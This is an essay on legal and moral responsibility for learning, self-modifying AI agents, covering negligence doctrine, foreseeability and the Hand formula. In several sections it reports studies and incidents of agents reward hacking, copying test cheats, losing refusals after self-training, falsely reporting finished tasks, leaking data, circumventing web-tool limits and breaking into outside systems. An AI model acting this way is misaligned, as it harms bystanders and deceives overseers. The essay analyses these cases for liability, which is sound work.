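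However, Tay is weaker evidence about learning than it first appears. Some of its offensive messages reportedly repeated what users had told it to repeat, which a frozen chatbot could also do. Microsoft had released a similar chatbot in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that millions of young people there were exchanging messages with it, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and that some of the press called it the "nicer" of the two. So Tay's problems probably came from combining learning with public exposure and hostile users. This still counts against Microsoft, since a good record in one setting was a poor reason to expect the same in a very different one.

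### What the extra care consists of

Miller and colleagues make four demands on developers whose software learns directly from the public. The first is to control the environment in which it starts learning, so that good influences build up and bad ones stay isolated. Microsoft could have recruited volunteers, regulated what they said to Tay, and recorded how it responded as the conditions varied. They also point to Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to classify users' posts and block the worst. The software published nothing of its own, so a mistake would mainly affect the person whose post was blocked, and that person could reword the post.

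Second, they demand better law and outside review by something like the boards that approve university research on human subjects. They think such a board would probably have objected to Tay. Their concern is consent, which they illustrate with a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, though Autopilot was not learning software. The driver who died had chosen to use it, but the driver of the truck he hit had not agreed to take part.

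Developers should also be exceptionally open about what they do not know. This is the information a review board needs most, because confidence that is reasonable for fixed software is not reasonable for software that can later behave in many different ways. Finally, Miller and colleagues want more testing, more safety features, more filtering and a longer wait before the software affects anyone outside the development team.

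More testing before release helps most if the agent then stops learning, or if someone repeats the tests whenever it changes, as Cursor does with Composer. An agent that edits its own instructions on a customer's laptop won't be retested unless the designer builds that in.

### Fault, or only having to answer

Calling a designer responsible may mean that the designer did something wrong, or only that the designer has to explain what happened, apologise and help to put it right. The claim that ignorance is a lapse is about wrongdoing. But ignorance cannot be a lapse if nobody could have had the knowledge, and Miller and colleagues themselves write that developers' poor understanding of learning software is not due to incompetence, because the nature of the software "effectively precludes such knowledge".

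They could reply that the lapse was releasing the software anyway. That is a better argument, but it doesn't make every such release wrong. As with the robot dog, blame depends on how large the risk is and what the maker did to reduce it. Microsoft skipped a reasonable precaution by letting Tay publish without a human check. If a designer takes every reasonable precaution and the agent still hurts someone, the 2008 argument shows at most that the designer must answer for it.

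Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, deal with this remaining case more directly. They agree with Matthias that makers may be unable to certify how a learning robot will behave, and they explain why by way of a theory called "probably approximately correct" learning. For some problems, this theory guarantees that if a program sees enough examples, the rule $h$ that it learns will satisfy

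$$\Pr[\text{error}(h) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for instance, there is at least a 95% chance that the rule is wrong in no more than 1% of cases. But some quite simple classes of rule are provably not learnable in this sense. The theory also assumes that the training examples contain no errors and come from a fixed distribution, and makers often cannot guarantee either. Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only how often the robot errs, not how serious the errors are, and a care robot's error might be hesitating in a doorway or dropping a patient.

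Engineers usually test a trained system on examples it has not seen. The test works only if those examples are representative of what the system will handle later. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment on decision trees, a simple learning method, in which overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data) reduced accuracy by 10–25% on most of the five tasks.

Unlike Grodzinsky and her colleagues, they accept that there may be nobody to blame for a learning robot's accident. They deny that this leaves a gap, because liability is a form of responsibility and has never required control in every case. Parents may have to answer for their children, owners for their pets, and factory owners for harm done by their workers. They also cite the maxim *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda*, roughly "whoever takes the benefits should bear the burdens". On this approach, society has to decide which harms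 to tolerate and how to distribute the cost of compensation.

The parents Marino and Tamburrini describe are at fault because they failed to educate or supervise their children properly. The maxim about benefits does not depend on fault, but it would require little compensation from a developer who gives away a dangerous agent, and it applies as much to a deployer who profits from the agent as to its designer. It gives a reason for somebody to pay, but Grodzinsky and her colleagues better explain why a careless designer deserves blame.

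### Whether useful learning is still allowed

Taken literally, the advice to limit neural networks would now rule out most agents, since they are built on language models, which are neural networks. Preferring predictability can also make agents less useful. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify its every action, and that it must be able to avoid a collision when there is no time to consult anyone. People therefore have to give up some control to benefit from such machines.

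This is a good argument for letting agents choose their own means, but not for self-modification. A taxi with frozen rules can choose a route and brake for a cyclist, but it cannot improve with experience after release. For some agents, that improvement is a large part of their value. An assistant that forgets every evening that its user is allergic to nuts is predictable, but more dangerous than one that remembers.

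The 2017 demands are easier to follow than the 2011 preference. They allow an agent to learn in controlled conditions and, after thorough testing, to keep learning in a limited release, provided that the developer tells the public about the dangers as well as the advantages. A designer can also keep the important parts of an agent's behaviour predictable, as a speed cap would have done for the robot dog. A shopping agent could learn its owner's tastes while a payment system outside its control blocks every purchase above £50 until the owner approves it.

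### When other people train the agent

Tay's users supplied the offensive material, but their responsibility does not necessarily reduce Microsoft's. *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) adapts a method of Floridi's that starts from a harm and traces responsibility back through the people whose actions contributed to it. Floridi's version stops at whatever those people had to work with, such as existing software. The paper adds an earlier stage, so that responsibility can pass back through the software to its developers. For Tay, that earlier stage is Microsoft's development of the chatbot, and the tweets came in the later stage.

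They do not think the earlier stage always belongs in the analysis. A company that sells paint and brushes is not to blame for a racist sign, but it might share responsibility for graffiti if one of its spray paints proved ideal for graffiti and the company did nothing to discourage that use. For software, they suggest looking at five features: how close it is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developer knows about or controls its future users, and whether its purpose is general or special. Responsibility increases with risk. Developers of software close to the hardware usually have little responsibility for later uses, and the same applies to the chipmaker whose circuits never change.

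The five features do not include how much other people have taught the software since its release. That seems right as a starting point, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them. The users who set out to corrupt Tay behaved badly, but that did not reduce Microsoft's responsibility for letting them do it in public. A designer's blame can shrink, however. If an owner removes an agent's safeguards and spends months teaching it to harass a neighbour, and the designer had taken reasonable steps to prevent this, most or all of the blame belongs to the owner.

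Ordinary use is harder to judge, because nobody is trying to teach the agent anything bad. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud* describes a hypothetical agent that has lived with its owner for years and learned a great deal about them. One evening it overhears the owner complaining, and it ends up defaming someone. According to the essay, people generally cannot trace such a system's actions to particular design choices or experiences, so there is little hope of calculating how much the designer and the owner each contributed to the defamation. It is easier to ask what each of them decided. The owner complained at home, as people do. If the agent could publish an accusation without first showing it to the owner, that was probably the designer's decision, and the agent's years with the owner did not change who made it.

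## What harm a designer can be expected to foresee

A designer who let an agent publish without a check may still object that nobody could have expected it to publish a libel. The strength of this excuse depends on what the designer had to foresee. The engineers who built the landlord's heating agent, for example, might foresee an exact act, such as the agent silencing the pressure alarm on a particular boiler one night in March. They might foresee a kind of harm, such as burns from a boiler whose alarm no longer sounds. Or they might foresee only that an agent able to rewrite its own rules will eventually do something nobody planned.

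English and American courts mostly ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, so a designer can be liable for a harm it did not think of. Hardly any negligence claim would succeed if the law required foresight of the exact act, because almost nobody has it. Foreseeing only that something unplanned will happen is too low a standard, since everyone who builds a learning agent can do that, and every harm the agent could do would then count as foreseen. Matthias's premise that nobody can predict a learning machine is mostly about exact acts, so it matters less in court than in an argument about blame.

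### How courts sort harms into kinds

In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and two days later it caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn when spread on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New South Wales, ruled that the operators were not liable for the fire. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways, but fire was a different kind of damage. Before this, English courts had followed a 1921 decision that made careless defendants pay for every direct consequence, however unlikely.

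The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 they won. Their evidence showed that the engineer of the ship that caused the spill should have realised that a fire was possible, though very unlikely. The Privy Council held that a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk when stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The two cases differed on whether the fire was foreseeable because the claimants in each had proved different things about what an engineer ought to know.

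In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible for a foreseeable kind of injury that came about in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a tea break. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps into the tent and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he was badly burned. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were exactly the injury to expect when children play with paraffin lamps.

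These rules leave open how broadly to describe a kind of harm. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), two teenagers jacked up a rotting boat that a council had left on its land, hoping to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council should have foreseen only that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords thought it should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt somehow, and the boy won. But in a 1964 case, a factory worker was injured when a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals and caused an eruption. He lost because the foreseeable danger was a splash.

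Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many but not all American courts follow on this point, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. In its standard example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing it over was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. In practice this test and the English one usually give the same answer, but under the American test the claimant must say exactly what the defendant should not have done.

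### Three accidents with one heating agent

Suppose the heating company let the agent change any of its own rules and gave it an email account for booking repairs. In the first accident, where the tenant was scalded, it is no defence after *Hughes* that the company never imagined its agent would write a skill to silence the pressure alarm. Boilers have pressure alarms because boilers can burst, so burns are the harm to expect when something turns the alarm off. The American test gives the same result, since this danger is a large part of what made it careless to leave the agent able to silence the alarm.

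In the second accident, the agent has noted that flat 12 is empty on weekdays. It mentions this in an email to a long list of contractors while arranging a pump repair, and someone who sees the email burgles the flat. If the tenant argues that the company was careless to let a heating agent rewrite its heating rules, the claim probably fails, because burglary is a strange result of that. The tenant would do better to argue that the company was careless to give an email account to an agent that stores people's routines, with no check on what it sends. Disclosure is the obvious risk of doing that, and burglary is a familiar consequence of disclosing that a home is empty. This argument would depend largely on whether people in the trade knew, when the company released the agent, that agents disclose what they store. The court would also have to decide whether the burglar's crime relieves the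 company of liability.

In the third accident, the agent starts running the pumps in short bursts at night. The vibration drives a colony of bees out of a wall, and they sting a passer-by. The company knew that its agent would do unplanned things, and this was one of them. But nobody would expect heating software to cause bee stings, so the claim should fail under either test.

### What happens when agents change themselves

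*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-modification makes agents less safe by measuring their behavior before and after they improved through practice. In the experiments that changed models' weights, the models trained themselves on tasks they had made up, and all of them became less safe. The researchers repeated the safety test on two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found a gradual decline. Another agent, built to operate a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training itself it did neither. Safety declined even when the self-made training material contained nothing harmful, so a designer who screened that material would have found nothing to remove.

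Changes to memory had larger effects. A coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies from its past attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with its notes in view. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models of the time a memory of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and then a new case. The models did what had earned good ratings before, at the expense of the customer or the business, in an average of 71.8% of cases with the memory and in none without it. For example, one medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

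The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the 71.8% doesn't measure how often an agent would acquire such a history by itself. But they also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It was stable up to round 50, and a designer who tested it then would have seen nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

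The other two routes were the tools an agent makes and its workflow, which is the order in which it carries out its steps. Agents that wrote a tool for one job and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of tests, averaged over eight models. One agent made a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify the patients. Another system refused 36.3% of harmful requests before it rearranged its own workflow to do better at coding, and 5.6% afterwards. The new workflow looked harmless because it only made three attempts and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed attempt even when the detail was harmful.

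These models are now more than a year old, and many of the tests measure whether an agent refuses a bad request rather than whether it injures a bystander. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent will hurt someone, but they are much better evidence that this kind of failure exists. Agents that learn from rewards can lose restraints that nobody rewards, as a heating agent would if it silenced an alarm to stop complaints. Simple remedies helped but did not fully restore the agents' original behavior. For example, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material raised its refusal rate only to 66.9%.

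### Agents among strangers and colleagues

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents built with OpenClaw for two weeks in a live but isolated setting. The agents had memory, email accounts and command-line access. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them fail.

One agent wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret. Its owner had to reinstall the set-up, and the message was still in the email provider's mailbox. An agent gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. Another disclosed the social security number and the bank and medical details of its owner, whom the researchers had invented for the purpose. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

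Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. One clear example is enough for that, and foreseeability requires roughly the same proof. After the study appeared in February 2026, a company that gives an agent tenants' routines and an unchecked email account would struggle to argue that disclosure was unimaginable. The study is weaker evidence about self-modification. The agents could rewrite their instructions, but these disclosures came mainly from their access to email and from misjudging whose orders to follow. The software was also at an early stage and often broke, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

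*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how agents affect one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer marked nearly every cheat "rejected", 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

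The models' weights never changed, only the record that the agents could read. The effect also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the effect mostly ended with the conversation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so it is hard to say how much of this happens in an ordinary company. But a designer whose agents work in teams now has good reason to expect that testing them one at a time will miss something.

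### What real incidents disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four things that its Claude models had done on real systems: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that most of the cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

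In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The tip went to spam and no investigator acted on it. The police first heard about it from Anthropic in October and called the delay "unacceptable".

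Nobody could have foreseen an invented witness in a Philadelphia murder case, but a designer could have foreseen the kind of harm. If a company sends a language model to random pages and lets it fill in forms, some of the forms will reach people who act on what they read, and some of what the model writes will be false. A novel environment and a gap in the instructions were enough to cause the accident, without any self-modification. The tip probably would not support a negligence claim, because it caused no loss that the law would compensate.

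Other incidents were more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four earlier cases, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet during exercises they had been told were simulations, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In July 2026 a model from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

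Companies do not always know what their own agents have done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that this search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January, and that the company found it only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

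### Whether every later designer is on notice

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have already settled much of the question. Their argument concerns deployers, but it applies at least as strongly to designers, who usually know more. It has four steps:

1. Published incidents show that agents exceed their instructions and take unauthorised actions that cannot be undone.
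2. Anyone who deploys an agent knows this or ought to.
3. The law requires foresight of the kind of harm and not of the precise way it happens.
4. So harm of this kind is foreseeable, and nobody can escape liability by pointing out that a particular agent was unpredictable.

The third step is *Hughes*. The point about unpredictability is close to what Grodzinsky and her colleagues said about blame, and it seems right in law too.

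"Exceeding its instructions" describes how a harm comes about, but foreseeability in law depends on the kind of harm. A wiped mailbox, a leaked bank number, a false statement to the police and a burst boiler have little in common except that nobody authorised them. A court that treated them as one kind would have to include the bee stings, and would in effect require designers to foresee only that something unplanned will happen. It makes more sense to treat each incident as putting later designers on notice of its own kind of harm and closely related kinds. By late 2026 that includes lost data, disclosed secrets, break-ins, false submissions to outsiders and abuse learned from strangers, as had already happened with the chatbot Tay, but it doesn't include everything an agent might do.

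The second step also depends on who the defendant is. A court could reasonably expect a model developer to have read Shao and colleagues. It would not expect that of a landlord with six flats, although he might have seen the Philadelphia story in the news. What a court would expect of an agent builder is probably closer to what it would expect of the developer, particularly if the builder advertises that its product learns.

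What a designer can be expected to foresee also depends on the date. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an anaesthetic paralysed two patients because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. The operations took place in 1947, and the profession was not warned of this danger until 1951. The patients lost, and Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", though he added that a hospital that made the same mistake after the warning would be negligent. The case therefore supports the argument about published incidents only for what a designer did after they were published. For a learning agent, it may be unclear which date counts. A company that released an agent in 2024 could not have read *Agents of Chaos* at the time, but if it still controls the agent in 2026, a claimant can argue that it should have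 acted on the warning then.

Judges and juries find it hard to ignore what they know happened when they decide what was foreseeable. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups of people much the same evidence about the risk of a flood. One group had to decide in advance whether the city should take further precautions, and about three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. The other group learned that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking those precautions. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

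Learning agents probably make this bias worse. Once the boiler has burst, investigators can open the agent's folder and find a skill for silencing the alarm, which makes the accident look inevitable even though, beforehand, that skill was one of thousands the agent might have written. The research literature has a similar effect because it is now so large that an expert witness can find a paper resembling almost any accident. A court should therefore ask whether a careful designer reading that literature at the time would have singled out this kind of harm, which is harder to prove than the existence of a paper mentioning it.

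### A known failure is not a forecast

A designer who has read all the relevant research may still be unable to predict what its own agent will do. In Vaid's experiments, a third of team agents cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a cheat. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. A designer who wrote such a sentence for a real product would probably think it harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI did, so a model's good record in one experiment may not carry over to another. In networks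 of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The British test has the same limitation. Its rate of 9 in 43 is alarming, but it applies to one model doing one exercise with its safeguards off, and nobody could have used it to predict which nine runs would go wrong. Anthropic thinks its models' behavior in the four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but Mythos 5 still attacked when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation.

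A designer cannot show that harm was too remote by pointing to the lack of a forecast, because it is enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. The lack of a forecast matters more in deciding what precautions the designer should have taken. The maker of the refund agent could have known from published work that one generous rating might change the agent's behaviour, but not that the change would happen between rounds 50 and 60. It could therefore have capped the refunds, even though it could not have known when to test the agent.

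## How much care is owed, and why it rises with autonomy and learning

The maker of the refund agent could have capped its refunds, but failing to do so was not necessarily negligent. Almost every useful product has foreseeable dangers, and the law does not require its maker to remove all of them at any price. American judges and scholars often use a formula from a 1947 barge case to explain how much care a defendant owes.

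In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five more barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug checked her lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

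In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He went through a century of similar cases and found no general rule about when a barge needs someone aboard. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on the probability $P$ that the barge will break away, the gravity $L$ of the injury if she does, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

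$$B < PL.$$

A storm or a crowded harbour makes the right-hand side larger. The left-hand side includes the burden of keeping the bargee aboard. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", since he has to go ashore sometimes. But tugs were constantly moving barges about in this busy wartime harbour, so Hand held that the bargee should have been aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, but none of the damage from the collision, which the bargee could not have prevented.

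$PL$ is the expected harm, the average loss over many such situations. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. If a precaution lowers the probability from $P_0$ to $P_1$, the useful comparison is therefore

$$B < (P_0 - P_1)L.$$

### A delivery robot

In a hypothetical example, a company runs one delivery robot, and an injury it causes costs $200,000 on average. If the robot's rules are frozen, the chance of an injury is 0.1% a year, so the expected harm is $200 a year. A yearly retest costs $500 and could prevent at most $200 of expected harm, so the company does not owe it.

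If the robot can adjust its own speed rule, injuries become five times as likely, but retesting every change brings the risk back to its original level. If the company then sends the robot into streets unlike any in its tests, the risk is higher even with retesting. The company could pay for an attendant to walk with the robot on the harder routes.

| Robot | Precaution | Yearly cost | Risk without it | Risk with it | Yearly saving | Owed? |
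|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, tested streets | Retest | $500 | 0.1% | 0% at best | $200 at most | No |
| Retunes its speed, tested streets | Retest every change | $500 | 0.5% | 0.1% | $800 | Yes |
| Retunes its speed, untested streets, already retested | Attendant | $1,200 | 1% | 0.2% | $1,600 | Yes |

The legal standard is reasonable care in every row, but it requires more of the company as the risk grows. A $500 retest is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 0.25 percentage points, and a $1,200 attendant is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. A court would need only some confidence about whether the reduction was above or below the threshold, not an exact figure for the risk.

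The example leaves out the company's other options. If a $50 speed limiter would prevent most of the injuries that the attendant would, the company would have a duty to install it. It would also have to provide the attendant only if that would cut the remaining expected injury costs by more than $1,200. The company could also keep the robot out of the new streets. Suppose deliveries there are worth $1,000 a year to the company and its customers. Staying out gives up that $1,000 but avoids $2,000 of expected injuries, a net gain of $1,000. The attendant's net gain is only $400, so the company should stay out.

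### Why the amount rises

Autonomy raises the amount of care owed because people have fewer chances to catch an error. Suppose one in every hundred emails an agent drafts would do serious harm, and a reviewer stops nine out of ten of those. One draft in a thousand then does harm. If the company removes the reviewer, one in a hundred does. Harm is now ten times as likely, although the agent makes no more errors than before, so precautions that were not worth taking may now be justified.

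*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case reported by the *New York Times*. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Showing him the offer before accepting it would have required only a few hours' delay, and he would almost certainly have refused.

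Adaptation raises the care owed for a different reason. Test results become outdated when an agent changes its rules, as they would have for the refund agent. The designer then has to retest, limit what the agent can change, or accept that $P$ may be higher than the last test suggested.

The cost of retesting depends largely on how often the designer lets the agent change its rules. An agent that can adopt new rules once a month needs twelve retests a year, while one that can adopt them every hour could need thousands. A designer who says that so many retests would be ruinous has to explain why the agent needed to change every hour. Sometimes there is a good reason. A delivery robot might learn which pavements ice over, and stopping it from learning would then cause some injuries as well as prevent others. Those lost benefits are part of the burden $B$, so Hand's formula does not always favour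 freezing an agent's rules.

An agent's access affects both how likely harm is and how bad it can be. A heating agent that can only adjust room temperatures may leave a tenant cold, but one that can also silence the pressure alarm may let a tenant be scalded. Removing access an agent does not need is often the easiest precaution, and it keeps working whatever the agent learns.

The number of robots also affects how much care the company owes. If it runs 1,000 frozen robots on identical rules, the expected harm is $200,000 a year, and one $500 retest covers all of them. Removing even a hundredth of the risk would save $2,000, so the company owes the retest, though it did not for a single robot. But if each robot learns separately, there will soon be 1,000 different sets of rules, and testing one robot will reveal little about the rest. The company could make them all learn from a single shared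 update, which is cheap to test, but a bad update that passed the test would affect every robot at once.

Irreversible harm calls for more care beforehand, because little can be done afterwards. An alert bargee could have saved the barge *Anna C* even after the propeller hit it, but nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent has published a tenant's medical records. Detecting it an hour later does little to limit the harm, so the designer has to do more to prevent it.

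Courts accepted that care rises with danger long before anyone built such agents. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd* (1994), contractors working on the port authority's cold store in Tasmania were welding near cartons of polystyrene insulation. *Strict Liability Restricted*, an article on the case, explains that this material is hard to set alight but, once lit, burns ferociously as a liquid fire. The insulation caught fire, and a company that stored frozen vegetables there lost them. The High Court of Australia held the authority liable. The majority said that the standard is always what is reasonable in the circumstances, but that a reasonable person takes more care as the danger grows. For a very dangerous activity, this care may be "so stringent as to amount practically to a guarantee of safety".

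Few learning agents are as dangerous as welding beside polystyrene. A court would have no reason to demand a near-guarantee of safety from the maker of an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but it might well demand one for an agent that can rewrite its own rules while controlling a gas supply. The danger comes from combining learning with hazardous access. An agent with the same access but fixed rules is easier to test, and a learning agent with no access to anything hazardous can do much less damage.

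### Standards written for AI

Hand's formula can be used to weigh a precaution but not to decide which precautions to consider. In *Position* (2024), Pan, Swaroop and colleagues try to fill that gap for AI agents by asking who is best able to prevent a harm and what a reasonable duty of care consists of. They use existing technical research to link each of three properties of AI systems (autonomy, complexity and adaptability) to kinds of foreseeable harm and to reasonable steps that developers can take against those harms.

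This gives a court a list of possible precautions and makes it harder for a developer to say that nobody knew what to do about an agent that adapts. But the law does not always require a precaution that researchers have shown to be possible. Someone still has to estimate what it costs and how much harm it prevents, as with the attendant.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the economics of law and concludes that agents mostly resemble ordinary products and that tort law needs to be adjusted rather than replaced. He sees the main difficulties in systems that are very complex or opaque, and in those where much of the benefit goes to outsiders. A company that had to pay for every injury its robots caused, but received only part of their benefit, might run too few of them.

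Herbosch also contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their treatment. The driver can take some precautions, such as keeping the car off roads it handles badly, but the patient can take none, so all the care has to come from other people. A child on the pavement when a delivery robot comes past is in the same position as the patient. On this reasoning, a designer should usually take more care over risks to bystanders than over risks to informed users.

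Yao's proposal is much more specific. It starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan things together, in which each person's part of the plan has to fit with the other's and each has to respond to what the other does. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer takes reasonable care if the agent's design enforces similar norms between the agent and its user. It has four requirements:

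1. Before doing anything high-risk, such as spending a lot of money or publishing a factual claim about someone, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets the user's approval.
2. When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long tasks, it checks from time to time that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
4. Whoever controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of the agent's instructions, actions, approvals and state. If the records are missing, a court may hold that against them.

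Some coding agents already ask for permission before they edit files or run commands. Yao objects that these checks are designed for technical risks and may not trigger when the agent is about to sign a contract or defame someone. Yao also thinks that a single permission screen during set-up gives little protection when the agent then runs for months. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode takes on a larger share of the fault, but this does not excuse a design in which permission to "send replies autonomously" also covers inventing accusations against a stranger.

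The main attraction of this standard is that judges could apply it by checking whether certain features were present, which takes less expertise than deciding whether a model's output was reasonable. But a feature can be present and useless; if an agent asks for approval forty times a day, its user will probably stop reading the requests. The four requirements also don't include testing rules the agent has changed. The delivery robot could confirm every address and log every turn while its new speed rule made it more dangerous each week. Yao's list seems better suited to agents that handle messages and money than to agents whose own rules are the source of danger.

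Another approach is to ask whether the agent behaved as a reasonable person would have. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, suggested in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a podcast interview, that courts could start with this test where agents and people deal with each other, as in online finance. A court would not have to look inside the model, just as it does not look inside a human defendant's head. The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn has proposed a similar test, which she calls the "reasonable algorithm".

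In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal judged her by the standard of a competent driver, although she was doing her best. On that approach, a company could not excuse its robot's driving by saying that the robot was new to the area.

Judging designers by comparing their agents with people can be too harsh or too lenient. An agent may make a mistake that would be careless in a person even though its designer took every reasonable precaution. Holding the designer liable for that mistake is close to strict liability. But a robot that drives as well as an average person may still have a careless designer, if the designer left out a $50 limiter that would have made it much safer.

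Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have courts examine an agent's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its developers, deployers and users took. This should work well for an agent that stays fixed after release, but one that modifies itself may have weakened its own safeguards. Investigators would need both the version the designer shipped and the version that caused the harm. They would also have to ask why the agent was able to change its safeguards at all.

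### The British statement and the American draft

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an influential group of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026 and concluded that English law can generally handle harm caused by AI without a new regime. The statement does not bind any court, but judges are likely to read it.

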